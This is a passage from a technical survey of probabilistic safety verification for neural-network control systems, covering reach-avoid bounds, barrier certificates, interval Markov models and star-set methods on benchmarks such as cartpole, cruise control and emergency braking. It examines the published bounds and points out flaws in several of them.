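Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, used such a network as the plant model and certified reach-avoid probabilities over 50 steps. Their method works backwards from the deadline. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of reaching the target safely by step $N$ from state $x$ at step $k$. At the deadline, $V_N$ is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps it is

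$$V_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in the target} \\ 0 & \text{in the unsafe set} \\ \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x] & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a Bayesian network, so the method computes a lower bound for each cell of a grid. It picks a threshold $v$ and looks for sets of weights that send the whole cell to states with a value of at least $v$ at the next step, for all noise up to a fixed limit. The cell's value is then $v$ times the probability of those weights times the probability that the noise stays within the limit, with all other weights and noise counted as failure.

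The experiments set the limit so that each state variable's noise stays within it with probability 0.99. For four variables, the noise in all of them stays within the limit with probability $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$. If $v$ is 0.95 and the suitable weights have a probability of 0.90, the cell's value is $0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.96 \approx 0.82$.

The factor of 0.96 applies at every step, so a cell ten steps from the target can't have a value above 0.67, however good the controller is. A noise limit about 1.5 times as wide would raise the factor to 0.9996 and this ceiling to 0.996, but more weights would fail the check because it would have to hold under larger disturbances.

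The model also draws new weights at every step of a run, while a real machine stays the same. Suppose the data leave the machine's mass uncertain. A wrong mass pushes every prediction in the same direction, so over 50 steps the errors can add up to 50 times a single error. With new weights at each step, the errors partly cancel and typically add up to only about 7 times a single error.

Redrawing the network at every step can also make the bound too pessimistic. Suppose a tenth of the plausible networks lead to failure whenever the model draws them. A model that redraws at every step will almost certainly draw one of them within 50 steps, whereas a model that keeps one draw for the whole run would fail 10% of the time.

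### Controllers chosen for their guarantees

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a puck that has to slide around obstacles to a target. The puck's state has two position variables and two velocity variables, and the controller applies a force in each direction. The learned plant model has one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The controllers in the main tests are look-up tables with one action per cell, so only the plant model is neural. Additional tests of how the method scales use neural controllers.

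They first trained a controller on the learned model with an ordinary reward for approaching the target and a penalty for approaching obstacles. They then built a second controller during the backward recursion by trying 100 actions at each cell and step and keeping the one with the highest certified value. Certifying a given controller took six hours on 90 processor cores, and building a new one took eight hours.

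The simulated rates come from 500 runs. The last column shows the share of states for which the method certified any probability above zero.

| Obstacle layout | Controller | Simulated success | Average certified probability | States with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Reward-trained | 78.9% | 21.2% | 63.9% |
| One obstacle | Built for certification | 94% | 78.9% | 80.8% |
| Three obstacles | Reward-trained | 80.5% | 19.2% | 48.4% |
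| Three obstacles | Built for certification | 94% | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| Zigzag course | Reward-trained | 81.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| Zigzag course | Built for certification | 100% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

The average certified probability rose three- to fourfold in every layout. The new controllers also succeeded more often in simulation, so they are better as well as easier to certify. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which penalized passing through an obstacle without making it unacceptable.

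The certified percentage in each row is an average over the whole state space, including states from which no controller could succeed, whereas the plotted simulations start from the task's initial state. The ratio of the two percentages therefore doesn't measure how loose the bound is. For the zigzag course, the reward-trained controller's certified average is 18.9% because about a fifth of the states have guarantees that average 98% and the rest have none.

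With a single obstacle, the new controller's guarantees average 98% over the states that have a guarantee, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. The noise factor limits every cell outside the target to 96%, so the target would have to make up at least 40% of those states. If its share is smaller, the computation must have handled noise differently from the published formula.

The certified value also depends on how the Bayesian network learned its weights. The results above use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. With variational inference, a faster approximation, the reward-trained controller's average in the one-obstacle layout was 39.9% instead of 21.2%. Variational inference tends to understate uncertainty, and its uncertainty estimates here were 5 to 10 times lower. Understating uncertainty can therefore raise the certified value even though the plant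 is the same. For the controllers built for certification, the two methods gave similar averages of 76.2% and 78.9%.

As with barriers, deeper plant models gave lower values. In a separate test on half the state space, the average fell from 81.1% with one layer to 76.3% with two and 62.1% with three. Sampling more weights raised the three-layer result to 86.7% and took 1.5 times as long, so the decline came from the proof rather than the controller.

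Calculations on the learned model cannot show that the model is wrong. For systems whose barrier and controller both come from data, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) therefore proposes checking condition 3 against the real system's behaviour during operation. Like the betting monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues, the proposed monitor keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

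### Certificates that change with time

The backward recursion has an advantage over a fixed barrier because it computes new values for each step, so a state near an obstacle affects the bound only if the system can get there in the time that remains. The time-varying certificates of Mazouz and colleagues from March 2026 apply this idea to polynomials. Their tests involve no neural networks, but the gains are directly relevant to the weakness of the Husky result.

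Their certificate $R(x, i)$ is a lower estimate of the probability of success from state $x$ with $i$ steps left, apart from some corrections. High values are now good, unlike with a barrier. Outside the target and the unsafe set, $R(x, i)$ may exceed the expected value of $R$ at the next step, with $i-1$ steps left, by only a small allowance $\beta_i$. In slightly simplified form, the bounds for a horizon of $H$ steps are

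$$\text{fixed: } \gamma - \alpha - H\beta, \qquad \text{time-varying: } \gamma - \alpha_H - \sum_{i=1}^{H} \beta_i.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the lowest value in the initial set, and $\alpha$ is the amount by which the polynomial may exceed zero in the unsafe set. A fixed certificate has to use the largest allowance at every step. If one step out of ten needs an allowance of 0.05 and the others need none, the time-varying bound loses 0.05, while a fixed certificate with the same largest allowance loses 0.5.

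The table compares the best values for a given horizon, with the polynomial degree in brackets.

| System | State dimension | Steps | Fixed certificate | Time-varying certificate | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 10 | 93% (24) | 94% (16) | 96% |
| Linear system | 2 | 20 | 89% (24) | 95% (16) | 96% |
| Room temperatures | 2 | 10 | 57% (12) | 81% (8) | 85% |
| Room temperatures | 3 | 10 | 5% (8) | 74% (6) | 82% |
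| Aircraft | 3 | 30 | 70% (24) | 99% (6) | 99% |

The gain is largest in three dimensions, where high-degree polynomials require a lot of computation. In the linear system, the fixed certificate's bound falls from 93% to 89% when the horizon doubles because of the term $H\beta$, even though more time can only make success more likely. The simulations of this system ran for 100 steps, so its true success rate within 10 steps may be below 96%.

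On a benchmark with a horizon of 50 steps, the certified reach-avoid probability was 37% with the fixed certificate and 78% with the time-varying one, both of degree 6. With degree 18, the fixed certificate still reached only 75%.

The time-varying search handles one polynomial per step, and its worst-case computation grows with the cube of the horizon. For the aircraft, it took 19 minutes over 30 steps, compared with 7 minutes for the fixed degree-24 certificate.

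Mazouz and colleagues also searched for a linear controller and a certificate together. A second linear system succeeded in 19% of simulations without control and 95% with the new controller. Over 20 steps, the time-varying method certified a success probability of 93% and the fixed one 77%.

Time-varying certificates also suit moving obstacles, where the unsafe set changes from step to step. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) extends them to this case for safety only and again obtains tighter bounds than earlier methods.

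The same approach could work for a learned plant model. Mazouz and colleagues note that it extends to general nonlinear systems if simpler functions enclose the dynamics piece by piece, as the linear functions did for the networks in 2022. The main obstacle is computation. The fixed barrier for the one-layer Husky model with four state variables had to meet condition 3 in 4,800 cells, which took almost six hours. A time-varying certificate with the same cells would have to meet 240,000 such constraints over 50 steps.

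## Upper and lower bounds set against simulation

A low certified probability may reflect a poor controller or a weak proof. Either could explain why a barrier certified only 33.1% for the learned cartpole model. An upper bound on the same probability helps to distinguish the two. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes lower and upper bounds for four neural controllers and plots them beside simulated safety rates. Its tool, UniQQ, handles only safety, with no target to reach, and trains the certificates without changing the controller.

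Suppose one certificate proves that a controller stays safe with probability at least 60%, and another proves that the probability is at most 65%. The controller then fails with probability at least 35%, and a better proof can't change that. If the upper bound is 99% instead, the lower bound may be low either because the certificates are loose or because the controller is often unsafe.

Bounds of 92% and 94% give the probability to within two points without simulation. They also limit the looseness ratio to 1.33, because the certified failure bound is 8% and the true failure rate is at least 6%.

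### Trying for certainty first

In UniQQ's plant model, noise affects what the controller sees, and the plant itself moves without noise:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t + \delta_t)).$$

The sensing error $\delta_t$ is uniform between $-r$ and $r$ in each state variable.

UniQQ first tries to prove that the system never becomes unsafe. It looks for a function $B$ that is at most 0 in every initial state and above 0 in every unsafe state. For some fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, $B$ at the next state must also be at most $(1-\lambda)B(s)$. A run that starts with $B \le 0$ then keeps $B \le 0$ and never reaches an unsafe state. Because the condition must hold for every possible sensing error, not just on average, the states with $B \le 0$ form a robust invariant set of the kind that Wu and colleagues look for.

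A weaker, "2-inductive" version requires $B$ to be at most 0 at the start and after one step. Whenever $B$ is at most 0 in two consecutive states, it must also be at most 0 in the next.

If UniQQ runs out of time trying to prove that safety is certain, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe forever. If the lower bound is below a preset threshold, it computes bounds for a limited number of steps.

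Zhi and colleagues tested four systems. The cartpole and the pendulum come from OpenAI Gym. Gym describes the pendulum's angle by its cosine and sine, so the pendulum has three state variables. Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside, and the controller has to bring it to rest. B1 is a small nonlinear system that must avoid a dangerous region.

| System | State dimension | Controller: hidden layers × neurons | Highest noise $r$ proved safe | Next $r$ tried | Failed runs at that level |
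|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 3 × 200 | 0.01 (2-inductive) | 0.03 | 207 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 × 200 | 0 | 0.01 | 675 |
| Tora | 4 | 2 × 200 | 0.02 (2-inductive) | 0.04 | 1,113 |
| B1 | 2 | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 43 |

A single failed run rules out certain success, so simulation can settle this question, although it can't settle a claim of high probability. At every noise level in the last two columns, the controller sometimes fails, so a better certificate could not have helped. But for the cartpole at 0.01 and Tora at 0.02, the ordinary search failed although no simulated run did. The 2-inductive search then succeeded, so the problem was the first certificate.

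Zhi and colleagues drew 10,000 starting states and simulated 10,000 runs from each, but their description leaves unclear whether the failure counts are out of 10,000 runs or all 100 million. The cartpole's failure rate is 2.07% in the first case and 0.0002% in the second.

The cartpole result also has a gap in its proof. The method assumes that the controller has a Lipschitz constant, but this controller has none because its output jumps between two opposite forces. The check therefore needs a further argument, which the paper doesn't give.

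### Bounds with no time limit

For the lower bound, UniQQ uses a stochastic barrier function $B$ with its allowance $b$ set to zero, so $B$ must not rise on average from any safe state. The probability of staying safe forever from a starting state $s_0$ is then at least $1 - B(s_0)$. Such a barrier can work here because the sensing error is bounded, unlike Gaussian noise.

For the upper bound, $B$ must lie between 0 and 1 and grow on average until the run fails:

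$$B(s) \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[B(s_{\text{next}})], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

The average of the discounted value $\gamma^t B(s_t)$ over runs never decreases with $t$. The discounted value tends to 0 on runs that stay safe forever and is at most 1 on runs that fail. The failure probability is therefore at least $B(s_0)$, and the safety probability is at most $1 - B(s_0)$.

The conditions of the published theorem can't all be met, because one requires $B$ to be lower in the unsafe set than in the initial set. But $B$ must also grow on average until the run fails, so it can't end below its starting level. The proof never uses the requirement that $B$ be lower in the unsafe set, and the bound is correct without it.

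The published check for the lower bound has a similar problem. As with a RASM, the verifier tests only grid points and requires a safety margin there, so $B$ must fall on average by at least that margin at every safe grid point. A RASM can meet this condition because the run ends at the target, where the lowest values can lie. Pure safety has no target where the run ends, so at a grid point next to the lowest value of $B$, the expected next value would have to be below the minimum, which is impossible. The published check would therefore reject every certificate that gives a bound above zero. Letting $B$ rise by the margin at each step would solve this, but the guarantee would then cover only a limited number of steps.

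The infinite-horizon bounds that Zhi and colleagues plot must therefore come from checks other than the printed ones. In all four plots, the simulated rate lies between the two bounds, which is some evidence that the bounds are roughly right but does not certify them.

The plotted bounds and the simulated rates are both averages over the same 10,000 starting states, so a difference between the worst start and the average start can't explain the gap, though it may for certificates that cover a whole initial set. The simulations stop after a finite time, so they overestimate the chance of staying safe forever.

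Zhi and colleagues also use simulation in training to tighten the bounds. If 95% of simulated runs from a state are safe but the candidate certificate gives a lower bound of 80%, the 15-point gap adds to the training loss. This can't make a false bound pass, because the verifier checks the final certificate without the simulations. They report average improvements of 47.5% for lower bounds and 31.7% for upper bounds, although their introduction gives 47.5% as the maximum.

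According to the conference version of *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification*, a search took three rounds on average, with about 14 minutes of training and 8 minutes of checking. Infinite-horizon lower bounds took 39 minutes for the cartpole and less than 5 for Tora, so state dimension alone doesn't determine the time needed. The 2-inductive versions were about 25% faster but gave looser bounds. The failure allowance for the lower bound becomes $2B(s_0) + c$, where $c$ is the most that $B$ can rise on average in one step. With $B(s_0) = 0.05$ and $c = 0.01$, the certified probability drops from 95% to 89%.

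### How the bounds change with the number of steps

The linear lower bound for $T$ steps has the same form as $a + bN$ and loses the same amount at each step. The exponential one requires

$$\mathbb{E}[B(s_{\text{next}})] \le \frac{B(s)}{\alpha} + \beta$$

in safe states. With $C = \alpha\beta/(\alpha-1)$, the published theorem gives

$$\Pr[\text{safe for } T \text{ steps}] \;\ge\; 1 - C + \big(C - B(s_0)\big)\,\alpha^{-T}.$$

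This can be false when $\alpha$ is above 1. Take a system that enters the unsafe set with probability 1% at each step, and let $B$ be 0 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones. The conditions hold for $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.01$, and the formula gives a safety probability of at least 98% at any horizon, but the true probability over 100 steps is 37%. The proof is wrong because it keeps halving $B$ after a run has failed, when a failed run should still count in full.

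Requiring $\beta$ to be at least $1 - 1/\alpha$ repairs the theorem, because $C$ is then at least 1 and the bound always tends to zero as $T$ grows. In the example, $\alpha = 1/0.99$ and $\beta = 0.01$ give exactly $0.99^T$, the true probability. Zhi and colleagues don't report the constants behind their exponential curves, so readers can't tell whether those curves meet this requirement.

The linear upper bound uses a function $B$ that is at most $m$ in safe states and at most $1+m$ in unsafe ones, and rises by at least $c$ per step on average while the system is safe. The published bound is $1 + m - B(s_0) - cT/2$, but its proof again wrongly applies the one-step condition to runs that have already failed.

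A correct version follows from counting the gains only while a run is safe. Let $p$ be the probability of staying safe for all $T$ steps. The expected total gain is at least $cTp$, and the expected final value is at most $(1-p) + m$. So $B(s_0) + cTp \le 1 - p + m$, which gives

$$p \;\le\; \frac{1 + m - B(s_0)}{1 + cT}.$$

For the exponential upper bound, $B$ is nonnegative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average, and each single change lies between $a$ and $b$. Once $T$ exceeds $B(s_0)/\varepsilon$,

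$$p \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,(\varepsilon T - B(s_0))^2}{T\,(b-a)^2}\right).$$

The table shows these bounds for the system with a 1% risk per step, using the corrected exponential lower and linear upper bounds.

| Steps | True safety | Linear lower | Exponential lower | Linear upper | Exponential upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 50.0% | 60.5% | 66.7% | 99.0% |
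| 100 | 36.6% | 0% | 36.6% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 0% | 13.4% | 33.3% | 96.1% |

At 200 steps, the published linear formula would give an upper bound of 0%, although 13.4% of runs are still safe.

In the experiments of Zhi and colleagues, the exponential upper bounds were always tighter than the linear ones, unlike in this table. The exponential formula depends on the largest possible change in one step, and the example system fails through a single rare jump. The formula gives a much tighter bound when the state drifts steadily towards the unsafe set. If $B$ starts at 1 and falls by an average of 0.1 per step, with each change between −0.5 and 0.3, the upper bound is 37% after 50 steps and 8% after 100.

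Both finite-horizon upper bounds apply only to systems that are certain to fail eventually, because $B$ has to keep moving in one direction while the run is safe. They suit the high noise levels at which Zhi and colleagues used them.

### Gaps and ratios from printed values

Zhi and colleagues show their bounds only as curves, without the values needed to calculate gaps or looseness ratios. In *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) print both bounds and simulated rates for three small systems without neural controllers. Two of them, Ong and Wang, also worked on UniQQ.

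Their discrete-time upper bound comes from reversing the inequalities in a theorem of Chen and colleagues. It includes a condition on unsafe states that prevents the error in UniQQ's finite-horizon proofs. The three systems are:

- a random walk that starts at −0.9, moves by a uniform amount between −1 and 1 at each step, and has to stay at or below 0 for 10 steps
- a predator-prey model with two state variables that has to stay within a distance of 2 from the origin for 50 steps
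- the continuous-time population equation that Xue used, now starting at −0.8, which has to come within 0.1 of zero before its size reaches 10

For upper bounds, the last column is the simulated failure rate divided by the proved minimum failure rate, so a higher number means a looser bound in every row.

| System | Bound | Proved | Simulated | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Upper | 51.41% | 47.94% | 3.5 | 1.07 |
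| Predator-prey | Upper | 82.02% | 81.41% | 0.6 | 1.03 |
| Predator-prey, older condition | Upper | 94.45% | 81.41% | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| Population | Lower | 98.99% | 100% | 1.0 | About 3,000 |

The older condition comes from *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) and requires a function that never exceeds a fixed limit. Both predator-prey rows use polynomials of degree 12, so the entire difference between 94.45% and 82.02% comes from the conditions. The simulated rate comes from a million runs and is accurate to about 0.08 points, so the remaining gap of 0.6 points is too large to be sampling error.

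For the random walk, the upper bound depended heavily on the polynomial degree. With the same settings, it was 99.9% at degree 8, 80% at degree 10 and 51% at degree 14. The degree-8 bound is consistent with an almost perfectly safe system, but the system fails in more than half of all runs.

The ratio for the population model uses the exact failure probability instead of the simulated rate. The chance of reaching size 10 first is almost exactly $(0.8/10)^5$, or 3.3 in a million. The certificate allows about 10,000 failures in a million, which is many times more but only one percentage point higher.

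The 98.99% bound is less reliable than the other values. A higher polynomial degree can't make the best possible bound worse, yet the reported bound fell to 98.04% when the degree rose from 12 to 18. With the constants used here, an error of 0.0002 in the certificate's starting value changes the bound by a percentage point, so small solver errors probably explain the drop. With constants that make the bound less sensitive to such errors, the best bound was 87%.

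### Telling a weak certificate from a false claim

If the conditions on a certificate are only sufficient, a search may fail because no suitable function exists, even though the claimed probability is correct. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) rules this out by using conditions that are also necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) deals with continuous certificates, which include neural networks. When the conditions are also necessary, a failed search means either that the claim is false or that the search missed a function that exists. An upper bound below the claimed probability would prove the claim false.

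Later work by the same researchers has moved away from the four UniQQ benchmarks. Xue and colleagues tested their conditions on equations with one or two state variables and criticised UniQQ's bounds for relying on strong invariance assumptions. UniQQ's plant model assumes that the state never leaves the region under study, whereas the newer conditions also work when that region is unbounded. In a 2025 workshop paper, four of the five UniQQ authors studied omega-regular properties, which describe behaviour over infinite runs, such as returning to a charging station again and again.

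## Vehicle benchmarks for cruise control, emergency braking and taxiing

The main vehicle benchmarks have deterministic equations of motion, and their randomness comes from the controller, the starting state or the camera. In the pendulum and robot benchmarks, it usually comes from a disturbance that acts on the plant at every step.

| Task | What is random |
|---|---|
| Cruise control with a randomised controller | Which action the controller picks in a given state |
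| Cruise control with star sets | The positions and speeds of both cars at the start |
| Emergency braking with a camera | Whether the network detects the obstacle |
| Aircraft taxiing | Which position and heading the network reports |

The methods also need no certificate function. They calculate the failure probability step by step up to a fixed horizon, rarely more than 50 steps.

### From a continuous state to a finite model

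Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied neural controllers with an unreliable actuator. With probability 0.2 at each step, the chosen action "sticks" and the plant carries it out twice.

From a single starting state, a computer could simply list all the possible runs. A set of starting states contains infinitely many, so the method groups them into boxes and follows the boxes instead:

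1. It splits each box until the network picks the same action everywhere in each piece.
2. For each piece, it computes one box that contains every next state if the action works normally, and another if the action sticks.
3. It repeats this for the new boxes until it reaches the horizon. A box that touches the unsafe set counts as a failure.

The result is a Markov decision process, a finite model whose transitions depend partly on chance (the sticking action) and partly on a choice (which piece of a box the real state lies in). The solver always uses the worst piece, so the calculated failure probability is an upper bound on the true one.

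Bacci and Parker tested a pendulum and a cartpole over seven steps. The pendulum model grew to about 225,000 boxes and took about 50 minutes to analyse, while the cartpole model grew to 75,000 boxes and took about 30 minutes. They mapped the bound across the starting states. The bound is zero in part of the pendulum's map, so no combination of sticking actions causes a failure from those starting states within seven steps.

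In this model, the true failure probability from a single starting state is either zero or at least $0.2^7$, about 13 in a million. Seven steps allow 128 different runs, and $0.2^7$ is the probability of the least likely one, in which every action sticks. An upper bound below that value would therefore prove that failure from that state is impossible.

### Transition probabilities as intervals

The cruise-control results come from a second method, presented in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022). It is designed for controllers that choose actions at random, with probabilities that the network sets in each state. Such controllers are common because random choices help an agent explore during reinforcement learning.

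These probabilities vary from state to state, so a region of states no longer has a single probability for each transition. Bacci and Parker therefore use an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. An optimiser finds the lowest and highest scores that the network can give each action within the region, and the method converts these scores into limits on the probabilities. If the limits for any action are too far apart, the method splits the region.

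Suppose the controller brakes with a probability between 0.70 and 0.85 in some region and accelerates otherwise. Braking leads to a region with a failure bound of 0.02, and accelerating to one with a bound of 0.30. The worst case within the limits is

$$0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.104,$$

whereas a braking probability of 0.85 would give 0.062. The solver uses 0.104, even if only a few states in the region brake so rarely. It repeats this calculation backwards from the horizon, so the excess builds up with every step.

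The published formula for converting scores into limits on action probabilities contains a mistake. The upper limit for one action should use the lowest score $x$ of each other action, but the formula uses $1-x$. If there are two actions and both have a score of −5, the controller picks each half the time, but the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.002%. The reported bounds are valid only if the code uses the correct formula.

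### The bounds for cruise control

In the cruise-control task, a lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second. A second car starts 3 to 10 metres behind it, at a speed of 26 to 32 metres per second. Its controller can only accelerate or brake, in both cases at 1 metre per second squared. The run fails if the cars collide.

Bacci and Parker compared three shapes of region: rectangles, octagons, and more general polyhedra with sides chosen to suit the controller. They also tried merging a new region into an earlier one that contains it, which makes the model smaller but coarser. The table gives the certified bounds on the probability of failure over seven steps, with run times in brackets. The second column gives the largest gap allowed between the bounds on an action's probability before the method split the region.

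| Region shape | Permitted spread | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.33 | 4.0% (176 min) | 8.4% (85 min) |
| Octagons | 0.33 | 3.1% (152 min) | 7.8% (60 min) |
| General polyhedra | 0.33 | 3.8% (113 min) | 47% (70 min) |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | 17% (64 min) | 62% (29 min) |
| Octagons | 0.5 | 12% (52 min) | 12% (30 min) |
| General polyhedra | 0.5 | 16% (48 min) | 53% (34 min) |

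All twelve values are bounds on the same failure probability, so the true value is at most 3.1%. The 62% bound is therefore at least 20 times the true value.

The paper gives the horizon in steps without saying how long a step lasts, but the physics of the task limits the step length. In the worst starting state, the gap is 3 metres and the closing speed is 4 metres per second. Even under full braking, the following car would close 8 metres before the speeds matched, so it hits the lead car after 0.84 seconds. The bound of 3.1% covers this starting state, so the seven steps must end before the collision. Each step can therefore last at most about 0.12 seconds, and the guarantee covers less than 0.9 seconds.

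About 8.5% of the permitted starting states lead to an unavoidable collision in this way, so over a horizon of a few seconds the worst-case failure probability would be 100% for any controller. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the car can use up the 3 metres within seven steps only if it accelerates almost the whole time. The certified 96.9% is therefore mainly evidence that the controller rarely does this, and only weak evidence that it keeps a safe distance.

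Two smaller benchmarks test the method on other systems. One is a paddle that has to keep a ball bouncing, and the other is a pendulum that starts within 0.05 radians of upright.

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | Best failure bound | Time for that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small starting set | 2 | 20 | 0% | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, large starting set | 2 | 20 | 0% | 33 min |
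| Cruise control | 4 | 7 | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 2 | 6 | 5.7% | 69 min |

For the large starting set, the analysis using octagons proved that the ball can't stop bouncing within 20 steps. Using rectangles with merging gave an upper bound of 63% on the same controller's failure probability, though the true probability is zero, because some rectangles were so large that they overlapped the unsafe set.

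The horizons are typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. Gym's standard pendulum takes 20 steps per second, so six steps would last 0.3 seconds if they kept that setting. Badings and colleagues certified a probability of 99.9999% for a pendulum with no limit on the time horizon, but their controller never acts at random.

An engineer can also remove the randomness in these benchmarks by making the controller always take its most likely action. The system would then be deterministic, so each starting state would either always or never lead to a collision. The 3.1% bound would no longer apply, because the new controller may behave worse than the original.

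### Distributions over starting states

A second group of cruise-control results puts all the randomness into the starting state. The tool that Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, presented at CAV 2025 follows a whole distribution of starting states through the neural controller and the plant. It represents the distribution by probabilistic star sets, or ProbStars. Each one is a set of states of the form

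$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m, \qquad C\alpha \le d,$$

where $c$ is the centre, the vectors $v_i$ give the directions in which the state can vary, and the coefficients $\alpha$ follow a Gaussian distribution. The inequalities cut off part of that distribution. The probability of the set is the probability that a random $\alpha$ satisfies them.

For example, suppose the gap between two cars is $50 + 5\alpha$ metres, where $\alpha$ is a standard normal variable. The set of gaps with $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 has a probability of 95.4%. If the controller has one ReLU neuron, which switches on when the gap exceeds 45 metres, the set splits at $\alpha = -1$ into two pieces with probabilities of 13.6% and 81.9%.

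The controller is linear on each piece, and the plant must be linear too, so the next gap is again a linear function of $\alpha$. If this gap is $49 + 5\alpha$ on the first piece and any gap below 41.5 metres is unsafe, the unsafe states are those with $\alpha$ below −1.5, which have a probability of 4.4%.

This calculation is exact apart from rounding, because every piece keeps its link to the original $\alpha$. The boxes of Bacci and Parker lose that link and grow a little with every step. With the exact calculation, however, each neuron can split each set again, so the number of sets may grow exponentially. The method also requires a linear plant, so it cannot handle even the pendulum.

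### Why every horizon gives 95.12%

Tran and colleagues tested a standard cruise-control benchmark from an annual verification competition. Its controller is a network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. An earlier method, NeuroSymbolic, had checked the same requirement, but it computes by how much the requirement holds, not a probability.

| Steps | Probability that the requirement holds | StarV time | NeuroSymbolic time |
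|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.12% | 1.8 s | 13 s |
| 20 | 95.12% | 5.9 s | 76 s |
| 30 | 95.12% | 9.1 s | 137 s |
| 50 | 95.12% | 29 s | 357 s |

The benchmark's controller normally acts ten times per second, so 50 steps would be 5 seconds.

The probability is the same at every horizon, which suggests that it does not depend on how the vehicle drives. NeuroSymbolic's margin is positive for every starting state at every horizon, so the requirement never fails within the set that both methods analysed. The missing 4.88% must therefore come from starting states outside that set.

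The arithmetic supports this. A Gaussian variable lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with a probability of 0.98758. The benchmark varies four quantities at the start, the position and speed of each car, and

$$0.98758^4 = 0.9512.$$

If the starting distribution is an unrestricted Gaussian, 95.12% is a valid lower bound, because the analysis covers only starting states within the cut-off range. If the cars can only start within that range, the certified probability is 100%. Moving the cut-off from 2.5 to 3 standard deviations would raise the lower bound to 98.9% with the same controller, provided that the requirement also holds for the added states.

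### A persistent unsafe gap

In *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, a talk on the logic behind these tests, Tran (2025) considered an event that does sometimes occur. The gap between the cars falls to the safe distance or less at some step up to $T$ and stays at or below it for the next five steps. The safe distance is 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed in metres per second, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second.

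| $T$ | Probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 to 3.41 in a billion |
| 20 | 1.902% to 1.907% |
| 30 | 1.21% to 1.25% |

The ranges are far narrower than any an interval Markov model has produced. But the probability falls as $T$ grows in the last two rows, which can't happen in the same system because a run in which the event happens by step 20 also counts for step 30. Either one of the values is wrong or the tests used different settings.

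The first row also can't include starting states beyond the cut-off. If the cut-off is the same as in the other cruise-control test, those states have a total probability of 4.9%. For an unrestricted Gaussian, the certified failure bound at $T = 10$ would then be 4.9% instead of 3 in a billion.

Another test raises doubts about the very small probabilities. Tran and colleagues applied the tool to ACAS Xu networks, which tell an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They tested a single piece of advice and did not simulate a flight. For one network and requirement, the exact analysis produced 376,352 sets, of which 80,621 were unsafe. The unsafe sets had a total probability of 9.1 in a million. Ten million random samples produced four violations, or 0.4 in a million, but about 90 would be expected if the exact value were right.

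A gap that large can't be sampling error, so one of the two calculations is wrong. Small numerical errors in tens of thousands of tiny probabilities could add up to such an excess. A similar check of the cruise-control value of 3.4 in a billion would need around a billion simulated runs to produce even three or four failures.

StarV also has a faster mode that discards sets whose probability is below a threshold and counts them as possible failures. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the same ACAS Xu analysis took less than 4 minutes instead of 21, but the upper bound on the failure probability rose from 9.1 in a million to 5.4%.

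Katz et al. (2023), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, analysed similar collision-avoidance networks together with the aircraft's motion. They overapproximated the network's advice, ran a model checker on that overapproximation with random aircraft dynamics, and refined the regions to tighten the result. This method is closer to Bacci and Parker's than to star sets.

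### Emergency braking with a camera

Tran and colleagues name emergency braking as another application of their tool, but the closed-loop results they report are for cruise control. The more informative work on emergency braking concerns a different source of failure, the camera.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) studies a car that approaches an obstacle and detects it with YOLO, a fast image-recognition network. A non-neural rule chooses between no braking, light braking and maximum braking, using the time left until a collision and a warning index based on the braking distance. If the network misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake in that step.

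A verifier can't describe every image the camera might record, so the method replaces the camera and the network with detection probabilities, each given as an interval. This turns the closed loop into an interval Markov decision process, which the model checker PRISM can solve. The experiments vary the width of the bins that group similar states and how much the method widens each interval as a safety margin.

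A simplified case shows how much the widening matters. Suppose the car gets five images before it is too late to brake and needs to detect the obstacle in at least one of them. If the network detects it with a probability between 0.80 and 0.90, the failure bound is

$$(1 - 0.80)^5 = 0.00032.$$

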